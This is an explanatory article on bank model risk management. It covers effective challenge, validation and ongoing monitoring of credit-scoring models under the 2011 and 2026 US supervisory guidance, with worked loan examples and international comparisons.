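# Effective Challenge and Ongoing Monitoring in Bank Model Risk Management

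## Models, model risk and what happens when conditions change

Model risk management is the work banks do to avoid bad decisions caused by their quantitative models. Banks rely on these models to approve loans, set aside reserves for losses, value securities and measure trading risk. One of the two central practices is effective challenge, which is critical analysis of a model by objective, competent people with the standing to get it changed. The other is ongoing monitoring, which means checking repeatedly that a model in use still works as conditions change.

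A model here is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The best-known account of how to manage models is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. US supervisors replaced this guidance, usually cited as SR 11-7, in April 2026. It divided a model into an input component that supplies data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form managers can use.

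### A score and a cut-off

Credit scoring is a familiar example of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes it as a "statistical technology that quantifies the credit risk" of a borrower. Lenders use it to judge applications, find new customers and manage existing accounts. The simplest kind is the application score. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, explains it in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examiners' manual whose text dates from March 2007. The lender gives points for items such as length of employment, time at the current address, home ownership and income, and adds them up. It then sets a cut-off score to match the risk it is willing to take.

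Suppose a bank makes one-year personal loans of $10,000. Its analysts study past loans, work out which answers on the application form were associated with repayment, and build a table that assigns points to each answer. An applicant's total corresponds to a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, here one year. The PD is 1% for applicants with 200 points or more, 3% for 180 to 199 points, 6% for 160 to 179, and 12% for those below 160.

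A repaid loan earns the bank $500 and a default costs it $6,000. The bank breaks even when 500 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, where p is the PD, which gives a break-even PD of about 7.7%. It therefore sets the cut-off at 160 points. Loans in the lowest approved band, with a PD of 6%, earn $110 each on average, while loans to applicants below the cut-off would lose $280 each. The decision depends on the PDs being roughly right. If the true PD in the lowest approved band were 10%, the bank would keep approving those applicants at a loss, and the loan officer would see no difference on the screen.

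### Error and misuse

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave two main reasons for it in 2011. One is error, when a model produces inaccurate output because of bad data, wrong assumptions, or a mistake anywhere from design to implementation. In the example, a programmer might feed monthly income into a field meant for annual income, or the analysts might have built the points table on a sample that left out renters.

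The other reason is misuse. Even a model without mistakes can do harm if a bank applies it outside the environment it was designed for. Some misuse is deliberate, as when the bank applies its personal-loan score to car loans, or to customers in a state where it has never lent. But the agencies added that banks may also do this "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes". In that case the bank uses the same points table, cut-off and procedure as last year, but the environment has changed, so continued use has become misuse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the general point that a sound model with accurate output can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

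A careful reviewer can find most errors before launch by reading the documentation, rerunning the code and testing the data, but cannot find inadvertent misuse then, because it has not happened yet. Validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits, therefore has to continue for as long as the bank uses the model.

### A change in who applies and a change in how they behave

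The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was built under and the conditions it is used in. Two kinds matter most for a credit score, and they call for different responses.

In the first kind of change, different people apply. Say a rival lender attracts many of the bank's long-employed homeowners, and a price-comparison website starts sending the bank younger applicants with shorter credit histories. People with a given score are as likely to default as before, but the bank now has more customers with low scores. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

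In the second kind, which statisticians call concept drift or concept shift, the same sort of people apply but the meaning of their data changes. For example, if the largest employer in the region begins to lay off staff, ten years with one firm becomes a much weaker sign of a safe income. The application forms look the same as they did the year before, but the applicants default more often.

The table applies each change to 10,000 approved loans.

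| Score band | PD in the model | Ordinary year | Different applicants | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and over | 1% | 5,000 loans, 50 defaults | 2,000 loans, 20 defaults | 5,000 loans, 100 defaults |
| 180–199 | 3% | 3,000 loans, 90 defaults | 3,000 loans, 90 defaults | 3,000 loans, 150 defaults |
| 160–179 | 6% | 2,000 loans, 120 defaults | 5,000 loans, 300 defaults | 2,000 loans, 160 defaults |
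| Actual total | | 260 (2.6%) | 410 (4.1%) | 410 (4.1%) |
| Model's forecast | | 260 | 410 | 260 |

The default rate rises from 2.6% to 4.1% in both cases, so a manager who watches only that rate cannot tell which has happened. If the applicants have changed, the model is still correct. It forecasts 410 defaults among the new customers, every band still earns money, and the bank's main task is to hold larger reserves than last year. If borrowers' behaviour has changed, the forecast is 150 defaults too low. The lowest approved band now has a true PD of 8%, above the break-even point, and the bank loses about $20 on each loan in that band while the model still shows a profit.

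An analyst might separate the two by using the usual correction for covariate shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a preprint on the validation of credit models, describes this as reweighting each past loan according to how common its type has become. In the example, the top band falls from 50% of loans to 20%, so its past loans get a weight of 0.4. The middle band keeps a weight of 1, and the lowest band gets 2.5. The reweighted default rate of the old loans is then 4.1%, so the change in applicants explains the whole rise. In the last column of the table, the mix has not changed, so every weight is 1, the expected rate stays at 2.6%, and 1.5 percentage points remain unexplained. The preprint's own procedure applies similar logic to a fall in a model's power to separate defaulters from other borrowers, and attributes any unexplained part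 to degradation of the model itself. That attribution is somewhat hasty, since a fault in the data feed could leave the same remainder, and someone still has to investigate the cause.

In practice, a change in who applies usually comes with a change in how applicants behave. The newcomers from the website may differ from earlier customers with the same score in ways that the form does not record, and so may behave differently. A recession alters who wants a loan and, as *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) points out, can also change how employment status and income affect the risk of default. Researchers also recognise a third category, prior-probability shift, which is a change in the overall rate of the outcome. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits the three-way scheme to a 2012 paper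 by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

The choice of test matters too. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, distinguishes discriminatory power (how well a model ranks borrowers from safe to risky) from predictive power (how close its estimates come to the actual figures). After the layoffs, the three bands default at 2%, 5% and 8%, so they are still in the right order. A validator who tested only the ranking could pass the model in the same year that its PDs became too low to use for setting a cut-off.

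### Why outcomes arrive late

The surest way to detect changed behaviour is to compare forecasts with what borrowers went on to do. For a one-year PD, the bank must wait a year after making a loan to have a complete result. It therefore has complete results for its January loans only in the following January, and for its December loans only at the end of the second year. If behaviour changes on the first day of year one, the bank will have made roughly 10,000 more loans at the old cut-off before it can fully compare forecasts with outcomes for its first month of lending. The wait is longer when forecasts cover a longer period. FICO scores, the most widely used US credit-bureau scores, rank consumers by the likelihood of serious delinquency over the next 24 months, according to the FDIC.

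The same delay affects model development. Developers need loans with known outcomes, so the newest loan in their sample is already a year old when they start work. If those loans date from good years, the PDs will be low. The Federal Reserve and OCC called validation an important check in benign periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. The bank also cannot learn how the applicants it turned down would have behaved.

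Banks can get some evidence of how well a model works before the final outcomes are known. For example, borrowers who will default in month ten often miss a payment in month three. The agencies recommended "early warning" measures that begin soon after a model is introduced, but warned that these do not replace back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes in a period that the developers did not use.

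Banks can also monitor a model's inputs, which are available immediately, but this can't detect every kind of change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested what monitoring could detect during the "blind period" between a decision and its outcome. It used about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with artificial changes added and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without outcomes detected the change every time the inputs moved. It missed the change when only the link between inputs and fraud had moved, which is the kind of shift that makes a model wrong. The paper is one independent researcher's preprint, and fraud is not lending, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to a bank's loan book. The miss will carry over, because if the inputs look the same before and after a change, no test of the inputs can tell the two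 periods apart. In the table, for example, the bank's scores in the last column are identical to those of an ordinary year.

### Who is supposed to notice

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three groups, which the OCC describes as three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk. In the example, this is the consumer-lending department, which owns the score, uses it every day and is responsible for its development, testing and performance. The second is independent risk management, whose staff validate the score, challenge the department's assumptions, confirm that the model performs as intended and report disagreements to senior management or the board. The third is internal audit, which checks that the validation took place on time, that the validators were competent and objective, and that the bank's list of models is complete. Auditors do not repeat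 the validation themselves.

Each group sees different things. Lending staff talk to applicants and may hear about the layoffs months before any default, but they also gain from approving more loans, at least until the losses arrive. Validators have less at stake in the volume of loans, but they depend on late data and on documents that the first group wrote. Auditors can confirm that a monitoring report exists and that somebody signed it, but this doesn't establish that the score still works. The OCC also observes that developers and validators have similar technical skills and tend to consult each other informally, which could jeopardise their independence.

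The duty to check models in this way developed over about a decade. In May 2000 the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), Bulletin 2000-16, reported several cases in which bankers had relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for profit and reputation, and many more in which banks had avoided large losses only by luck. The OCC told national banks to use three procedures where circumstances warranted: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with later events. It also expected internal audit to verify that no model entered production without formal approval. In the papers of a February 2006 workshop on scoring models, the OCC (2006) warned that model risk rose as banks extended these models from single loans to whole portfolios and to regulatory capital, and the OCC's opening speaker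 said that validation includes watching for evidence that contradicts the model. In April 2011, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that covered the development, use and governance of models as well as their validation. The OCC (2011) replaced Bulletin 2000-16 with this guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), cites only "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years", though the crisis is the obvious background.

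By 2011, a large US bank was supposed to have people who built its models, people who challenged them and people who checked that the challenge took place. All of them see outcomes late, and some have reasons to prefer the answer the model already gives. Do these people notice when a model stops working?

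## What the rules ask and how binding they are

On 17 April 2026, US supervisors changed both what they ask of banks in managing model risk and what happens to banks that don't do it. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new guidance, SR 26-2, and withdrew the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the examiners' handbook that described the three lines of defence.

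Most of the main ideas survive, including effective challenge, validation and ongoing monitoring, but much of the detail has gone.

| Duty | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory, even if its inputs are expert judgment | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory |
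| Which banks | All banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in development or use and no stake in the result | Validators have enough independence to stay objective |
| Frequency | A review of each model at least once a year, and full validation at some fixed interval | No set interval |
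| Monitoring | A regular programme that includes checks on data and code and comparison with benchmark models | An evaluation of whether the model still performs as expected when conditions change |
| Overrides | Banks record them, evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Legal force | Not binding, but "all banks should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | Not enforceable, and non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

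### Which models and which banks

The new definition adds the word "complex" and drops mathematical theories. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The personal-loan score is probably still a model, because analysts used statistical methods to derive its points from past loans, even though a loan officer only adds them up. A bank could argue about whether the score is complex, however. A rule that a manager set by instinct, such as refusing anyone with less than six months in a job, would fall outside the definition.

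The Federal Reserve and OCC were warier in 2011, when they described spreadsheets and small databases that staff build for themselves as "particularly prone to model risk". The 2026 exclusion covers only simple calculations, but a spreadsheet can become complicated over several years without anyone deciding that it is now a model. If it is missing from the bank's list of models, nobody will validate it. The law firm Orrick compared the 2011 and 2026 guidance in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and suggested that banks reassess their lists, since rule-based systems, spreadsheet calculations and tools with qualitative inputs may no longer need full model risk management.

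The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 definition is limited to adverse financial consequences. The Federal Reserve had announced in June 2025 that it would drop reputational risk from its examinations.

A bank now sorts the models that meet the narrower definition by materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). If the bank judges a model immaterial, it can limit its work to keeping the model on the list, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions that would make it material. The 10,000 personal loans in the example total $100 million, which is 0.2% of assets at a bank with $50 billion, so that bank might well judge the score immaterial. The score would then get less scrutiny than under the 2011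 guidance, which called for a yearly review.

The 2011 guidance had no size threshold. The Federal Reserve's covering letter applied it to every banking organisation it supervised, with allowance for size, complexity and use of models. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, which probably comes from the FDIC's separate adoption of the guidance in June 2017. In 2026 the agencies wrote that the revised guidance would be "most relevant" to banks above $30 billion. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), its letter to the banks it supervises, says more directly that the guidance generally does not apply to models at banks of $30 billion or less, unless the bank has significant exposure to model risk. A small bank that lends nationwide through an automated score could fall within that exception, but the bank would usually be the first to decide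 whether it does.

### Independence

Orrick describes independence as "de-emphasized" in the new guidance and calls this a notable shift. The evidence is the agencies' statement that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". But the agencies had said something similar in 2011. They accepted that separate reporting lines could support independence, but added that it "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They also allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. So a bank that put its validators in a separate department and then ignored them would have failed under the 2011 guidance too.

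The larger loss is in the supporting detail. The 2011 guidance said validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. It called for pay and performance reviews tied to the quality of validation, explicit authority for validators to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and authority for control staff to restrict a model's use. It also offered a practical test of influence, which was whether the bank could point to cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. In 2026 the agencies kept the general requirement of effective challenge and mentioned conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but they no longer spell out how a bank would show that it meets the requirement.

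The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also gave banks more room to use a model before anyone has validated it. In 2011 they had accepted this where, for example, there was too little data for the necessary tests, and had let control staff grant temporary exceptions. They now give "an urgent business need" as an example of a sufficient reason, and suggest limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime. The business that wants the model is usually the one that feels the urgency, so a validator may find this argument hard to resist.

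### Review, monitoring and overrides

The annual duty in the 2011 guidance was lighter than many banks believed. The guidance called for a periodic review of each model, "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The review could simply confirm last year's work. Separately, the agencies described full validation "at some fixed interval" as good practice but did not specify the interval. For the loan score, a validator might spend a few days on the yearly review, comparing default rates with forecasts and checking for changes in the applicants. Full validation would mean re-examining the data, the assumptions and the code.

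Neither duty is in the 2026 guidance. The words "annual" and "annually" do not appear in it, and it drops the annual review of model risk policies by the board or its delegates. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and limits on data. The frequency of monitoring reports depends on the nature of the model, its materiality and the availability of new data. This is sensible for a model that has not changed and matters little. But a fixed date forces someone to check a model that seems to be working, which may have errors nobody has noticed.

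The core of ongoing monitoring remains, in that banks still watch for changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and market conditions. The agencies have added the relevance of the data to this list and removed the descriptions of particular checks, such as verifying code and data feeds, repeating sensitivity tests, and using early-warning measures while outcomes are still unknown.

The agencies also softened what they expect banks to do about bad results. In 2011 they wrote that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" when outcomes consistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds, and in 2026 they changed this to "may be warranted". They made similar changes throughout the guidance. The 2011 text repeatedly states what banks "should" do, whereas the 2026 text mostly describes "sound practice" and uses "should" only in a footnote about generative and agentic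 AI, which are out of scope.

The 2026 US guidance on model risk no longer mentions overrides or gives banks a reason to record them, though many probably still will. In 2011 the agencies treated an override as a sign that a model was not performing as intended or had limitations, and they expected banks to evaluate the reasons and analyse how the overridden cases turned out. If loan officers who had heard about the layoffs refused applicants whom the score approved, a validator could use a record of those refusals to spot the problem well before defaults revealed it. The 2026 guidance mentions overlays, the adjustments a bank makes to a whole portfolio, as one response to a model that has deteriorated. It also encourages feedback from users in general terms.

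### How guidance came to work like a rule

Guidance describes how an agency intends to use its existing powers. Unlike a regulation, it creates no legal duties, so a bank could not break the law by departing from the 2011 guidance. But it could receive a matter requiring attention (MRA), a finding in which examiners tell a bank to correct a deficiency. Examiners can issue an MRA for a weak practice before the practice has broken any law or caused any loss. An examiner who thought a bank's validation was poor would naturally look to the guidance for a description of good validation.

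Banks' own procedures also made the 2011 guidance more binding in practice. The guidance called for banks to write policies consistent with it and for internal auditors to check that validation work followed it. Once a bank had copied a recommendation into its policy, its auditors could report any departure as a breach, regardless of the guidance's legal status.

Supervisors tried to correct this well before 2026. In September 2018 they issued a joint statement that guidance does not create binding obligations and that they do not criticise banks for "violations" of it. Bank trade groups then petitioned for a regulation that would hold future officials to the statement, and asked whether "criticism" included MRAs. The agencies proposed such a rule in November 2020, with wording that covered MRAs. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) added the statement to the Fed's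 regulations from May 2021. The 2026 guidance repeats the promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" and cites these earlier rules in a footnote. The promise now appears in the guidance itself, where bankers and examiners will read it.

The earlier promise seems to have had little effect on model risk management. In October 2025, more than four years later, the OCC reported that banks had understood the guidance to require full validation of models every year. Even small, simple banks carried out full annual validations, or set up in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC told community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that it did not require annual validation. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how extensively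 it validated its models, if the bank's choice was reasonable. The OCC said it would repeat this to its examiners, which suggests that some of them had misread the guidance too.

Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect, and the Federal Reserve had not sent the guidance. GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that the guidance was a rule.

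The Act adopts a broad definition of a rule: an agency statement with future effect that is designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. GAO found that the guidance met this definition because it set out the Federal Reserve's expectations for how banks would manage models from then on. The most relevant exception covers internal agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO found that it did not apply, because banks use models in core business activities and the guidance could lead them to change how they operate. The Federal Reserve had argued that such letters are not binding. GAO agreed that the guidance was non-binding but found that it was still a rule under the Act, since Congress had meant the Act to cover guidance documents as well.

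GAO decided only that Congress should have had the chance to review the guidance. Critics sometimes read more into the finding. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, says GAO concluded that the guidance was a rule "carrying full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". GAO's opinion is still useful evidence of how the guidance worked, because in reaching it GAO found that a non-binding text had a substantial effect on banks.

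### What examiners can still do

The 2026 guidance still allows supervisory action, but a footnote limits it to violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". The FDIC's letter similarly says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner therefore cannot object merely because a bank skipped a step in the guidance, but can object that its management of models is unsafe.

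The OCC and the FDIC have since defined "unsafe or unsound" practices for formal enforcement and revised the framework for issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs). They did so in a final rule of 27 August, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which takes effect on 2 November 2026. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already caused harm or, if continued, be likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. In their announcement, the OCC and FDIC (2026) gave material financial risks priority over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

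The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). It could presumably withdraw that guidance more easily than the OCC and FDIC could repeal the rule.

The loan example illustrates how high this bar is. In an ordinary year the bank earns $3.31 million on its 10,000 loans. When borrowers' behaviour changes and nobody notices, it earns about $2.34 million, because 150 extra defaults cost $6,500 each in losses and forgone income. The model is wrong and the monitoring has failed, but the bank still profits from the portfolio. An examiner would struggle to call that material harm to a bank with billions in assets. The case would be stronger if the same error ran through several larger portfolios, but proving it would depend on outcomes that arrive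 a year or more late.

### The case for loosening and the case against

Supporters of the change argue mainly that full annual reviews of minor models are costly and disproportionate, because they take validators' time away from models that could make the bank fail. The OCC's account of small banks revalidating everything each year supports this, though its bulletin doesn't say how many banks did so or what they spent. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the October 2025 easing. Its president, Rob Nichols, argued in ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) that the OCC's measures would keep regulators focused on material financial risks.

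The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance, but the trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed and wanted more consistent supervision and auditing of models instead. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, since the trade group's members pay for compliance and the executives run departments that the guidance helped to justify. Still, the executives know how their banks treat validators, and the guidance gave those validators practical support. A validator who wanted the lending department to withdraw a profitable score could point to what the supervisor expected, but must now rely on the bank's own policy, which the bank can change.

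Risk.net's later report, *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, found that banks were pleased they could prioritize their model reviews but worried about further policy changes. One model risk executive told Risk.net that "nobody knows what to do".

Two public-interest groups objected to the 2020 proposal on the status of guidance. One argued that supervisors need to be able to criticise imprudent practices before these become violations or serious threats to safety, especially at large banks, where delay could lead to a wider crisis. One of the groups also warned that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance. The agencies partly agreed with the first point. They refused the trade groups' request to limit MRAs to broken laws and demonstrably unsafe practices, arguing that finding weaknesses early protects banks and costs less than dealing with the consequences. By August 2026 the OCC and the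 FDIC had moved some way towards the trade groups' position.

The cost argument is persuasive for small banks and minor models. It is weaker for the most important models at the largest banks, because the OCC's examples of wasted effort come from community banks. For those large banks, the agencies could have stopped asking for full validation at fixed intervals but kept the yearly review, which was cheap by comparison, and the analysis of overrides, which uses information the bank already has.

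### Britain, Canada, the euro area and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept or added detail. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Like the US guidance, it sets expectations and is not itself law. But the PRA expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management, and a separate statutory regime makes that person answerable to the regulator. The principles, which also cover models that use AI, call for a validation function independent of model developers and owners, performance monitoring, and periodic revalidation.

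Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader in scope, covering insurers as well as banks and expressly including AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects independent review and continued monitoring in proportion to each model's risk. As in Britain, these are supervisory expectations, not legislation.

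The European Central Bank's guide to internal models is narrower but has more legal force behind it. It covers the models that large euro-area banks need permission to use for calculating their capital requirements, and since July 2025 it has included a section on machine learning. The guide only explains how the ECB interprets the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, but the regulation itself is binding. It requires banks to review their estimates at least once a year and to document overrides, the two duties that the US agencies removed from their guidance. US capital rules have also contained binding duties. The 2011 guidance noted that the rules for banks using advanced methods included explicit validation requirements, so the duty to validate those models never came from guidance alone.

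The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025. The guidelines are specifically about AI, while the British and Canadian documents cover it as one kind of model among others.

A US bank may face different expectations for similar models. If its London subsidiary has permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, the PRA expects it to have an independent validation function and to revalidate its models periodically. The parent in New York can set its own timetable for revalidation.

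## Setting up effective challenge

A bank starts by listing its models, because it can't challenge a model it doesn't know it has. It then ranks them by materiality and assigns each one a reviewer, who examines the design, tests the model and reports any problems. Someone with authority approves the model, approves it with conditions or rejects it, and someone later checks that the developers fixed the problems. Most of the detail on these steps comes from the 2011 guidance and two manuals for examiners issued while it was in force: the OCC's 2021 handbook and the FDIC's October 2025 module on model risk management.

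### Listing, ranking and assigning

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to include models in use, under development, and recently retired in their model inventories, and to put one party in charge of a firm-wide inventory. Each entry would give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its input sources, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. The OCC's handbook added a field for whether one model's output is another's input.

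That field can change a model's ranking. The personal-loan score might count as immaterial if the bank considers only the size of its loans. But if the bank also feeds the score's PDs into the model that sets its loss reserves, an error in the score will carry over into the reserves. The lending department may not even know about this second use.

A model's rating depends on its inherent risk as well as its materiality. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies said in 2026 that inherent risk rises with a model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data. Banks typically use the rating to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate each model, so a department that rates its own models has a reason to rate them low. Risk staff should at least confirm the rating.

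The reviewer needs independence from the developers and users, the technical skill to examine the model in detail, and some knowledge of the business it serves. The FDIC's module also bars both the business and the developers from writing or altering the scope of the validation. Otherwise, developers could avoid unfavorable findings by leaving the weakest part of the model out of the review.

### Examining and testing the design

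The reviewer starts with the developers' documents, which should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what it assumes. The developers can answer questions, but the reviewer can't rely only on them. For the loan score, the reviewer would ask why the developers chose those years of data, which past loans they left out, and how they handled blank answers. The FDIC also told examiners to check whether each variable's effect runs in a sensible direction. A table that gave more points for a shorter time in a job would need a very good explanation, however well it fitted past loans.

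The reviewer then tests the model. In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer changes an input or a setting slightly and checks that the output moves by about the expected amount. A large jump suggests that the model is unstable. The analysis also shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the score gives 30 points for owning a home, and that 1,200 of the 2,000 loans in the lowest approved band (160 to 179 points) went to homeowners, spread evenly across the band. If the reviewer halves the award to 15 points, every homeowner who scored between 160 and 174 falls below the cut-off. The bank would lose about 900 of its 10,000 approved loans, so the reasoning behind those 30 points deserves close review.

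The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended changing several inputs together, which can reveal unexpected interactions. This works well for complicated models but reveals little about a points table, because the table only adds the items up. If a short time in a job adds far more risk for a borrower who has also just moved house, the score won't reflect that, and the reviewer has to look for the pattern in the loan data.

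Testing a model with extreme values shows where it stops making sense. If a score gives one point for every $2,000 of income and has no upper limit, an applicant who reports $320,000 reaches the cut-off on income alone, even with no job history and no fixed address. Capping the income input fixes this. In its handbook, the OCC told examiners to check whether testing had set caps and floors on inputs.

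The reviewer may also build or buy a benchmark model, an alternative to compare with the one in use. For the loan score, this could be a credit-bureau score or a simple model that the reviewer fits to the same loans. The agencies expected banks to investigate any discrepancy, but noted that the benchmark is also a prediction, so a discrepancy does not prove the bank's model wrong. They also warned that a close match could create a "false degree of comfort". Two models fitted to the same good years will tend to make similar predictions, and both may be wrong about a recession.

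Benchmarks and sensitivity tests matter more when a bank buys its model from a vendor, since the vendor may keep the code secret. The reviewer can still enter made-up applicants to see how the scores change, and compare the model's results with actual defaults among the bank's own borrowers.

### An assumption that holds only while house prices rise

Suppose the developers fitted the loan score to six years of loans, during which local house prices rose every year. Homeowners defaulted less often than renters with similar jobs and incomes, so ownership earns 30 points. The developers had set aside a fifth of the loans to test the score. Among those loans, homeowners and renters in the 160–179 band both defaulted at 6%, as forecast.

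The reviewer asks why owning a home should make someone more likely to repay a personal loan. The developers answer that owners tend to have savings, and that an owner who loses a job can sell the house or borrow against it. But selling or borrowing helps only if the house is worth more than the mortgage. The score therefore depends on the unwritten assumption that house prices will not fall. The loans set aside cannot test this assumption because they come from the same six years.

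The reviewer needs loans from another period. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention this out-of-time testing in the 2026 guidance, along with out-of-sample testing, which uses loans the developers set aside. Testing the score on the following year's loans would not help if prices were still rising. But the bank once bought a small lender in a state where house prices had fallen, and it kept the lender's records. The reviewer scores those old loans and finds 1,000 in the 160–179 band.

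| Borrowers in the band | Old loans | Defaults forecast at 6% | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 600 | 36 | 66 | 11% |
| Renters | 400 | 24 | 28 | 7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 94 | 9.4% |

In a sample of this size, chance would typically move the number of homeowner defaults by about six in either direction, so it is a poor explanation for 30 extra. The four extra defaults among renters could easily be chance. Careless application checks at the old lender, which the developers might suggest as the cause, should have raised defaults among its renters too. The records are good evidence that the 6% figure depends on house prices, though one lender's records can't show that homeowners will always behave this way.

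If the bank's own borrowers behaved like the old lender's, the bank would lose $258,000 on the 1,200 homeowners in the band, whose loans earn $132,000 in an ordinary year. It would still earn $36,000 on the 800 renters.

### Findings, conditions and follow-up

The reviewer's report should open with a summary that a manager can follow, state what the model is for, and explain the economic conditions under which it may fail. The FDIC's module suggests that the report also list assumptions missing from the developers' documents, such as the one about house prices. The module's example grades are pass, pass with conditions, and fail.

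If a review found significant deficiencies, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected the bank to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until the developers had fixed them. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the regulators expected the bank to reject the model. Rejecting the loan score over a weakness in one band would close a business that earns $3.31 million in an ordinary year, but approving it without conditions would leave the bank exposed the next time house prices fell.

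Conditional approval suits this case if the conditions are specific enough to check. The bank could require the lending department to raise the cut-off for homeowners to 180 once a named house-price index has fallen for two consecutive quarters. A named member of the risk staff would check the index every quarter. The developers would have nine months to add house prices to the model, after which the approval would lapse. A condition such as "use with caution in a weak housing market" would be useless, because nobody could tell whether the lending department had complied. Even a precise condition needs someone to enforce it, as JPMorgan learned after conditionally approving a trading-risk model in 2012.

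The lending department may dispute the finding. In a small bank, one manager may supervise both the developers and the validators. The OCC suggested that such a bank send disagreements to a management committee for a vote, and said that manager would typically abstain.

Following up on findings mostly means tracking them. The FDIC told examiners to consider whether the bank recorded findings in one central system, whether developers met their deadlines, and whether missing a deadline had consequences, such as raising the finding's severity. Examiners were also to consider whether a validator or another independent party had confirmed each repair, since developers who close their own findings are judging their own work.

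### Incentives, competence and influence

A bank can complete all these steps on schedule without anyone seriously challenging a model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC therefore set three conditions for effective challenge: incentives, competence and influence. The table lists what an examiner could look for under each condition. Many of the signs and requests come from the FDIC's module, while others, such as comparing draft reports with final ones, extend it.

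| Condition | What satisfies it | How its absence shows | What an examiner could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Reviewers gain nothing from approving a model, and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews | Findings grow milder between draft and final report, or severity drops just enough for a model to pass | Bonus criteria, draft reports, a record of who set the scope |
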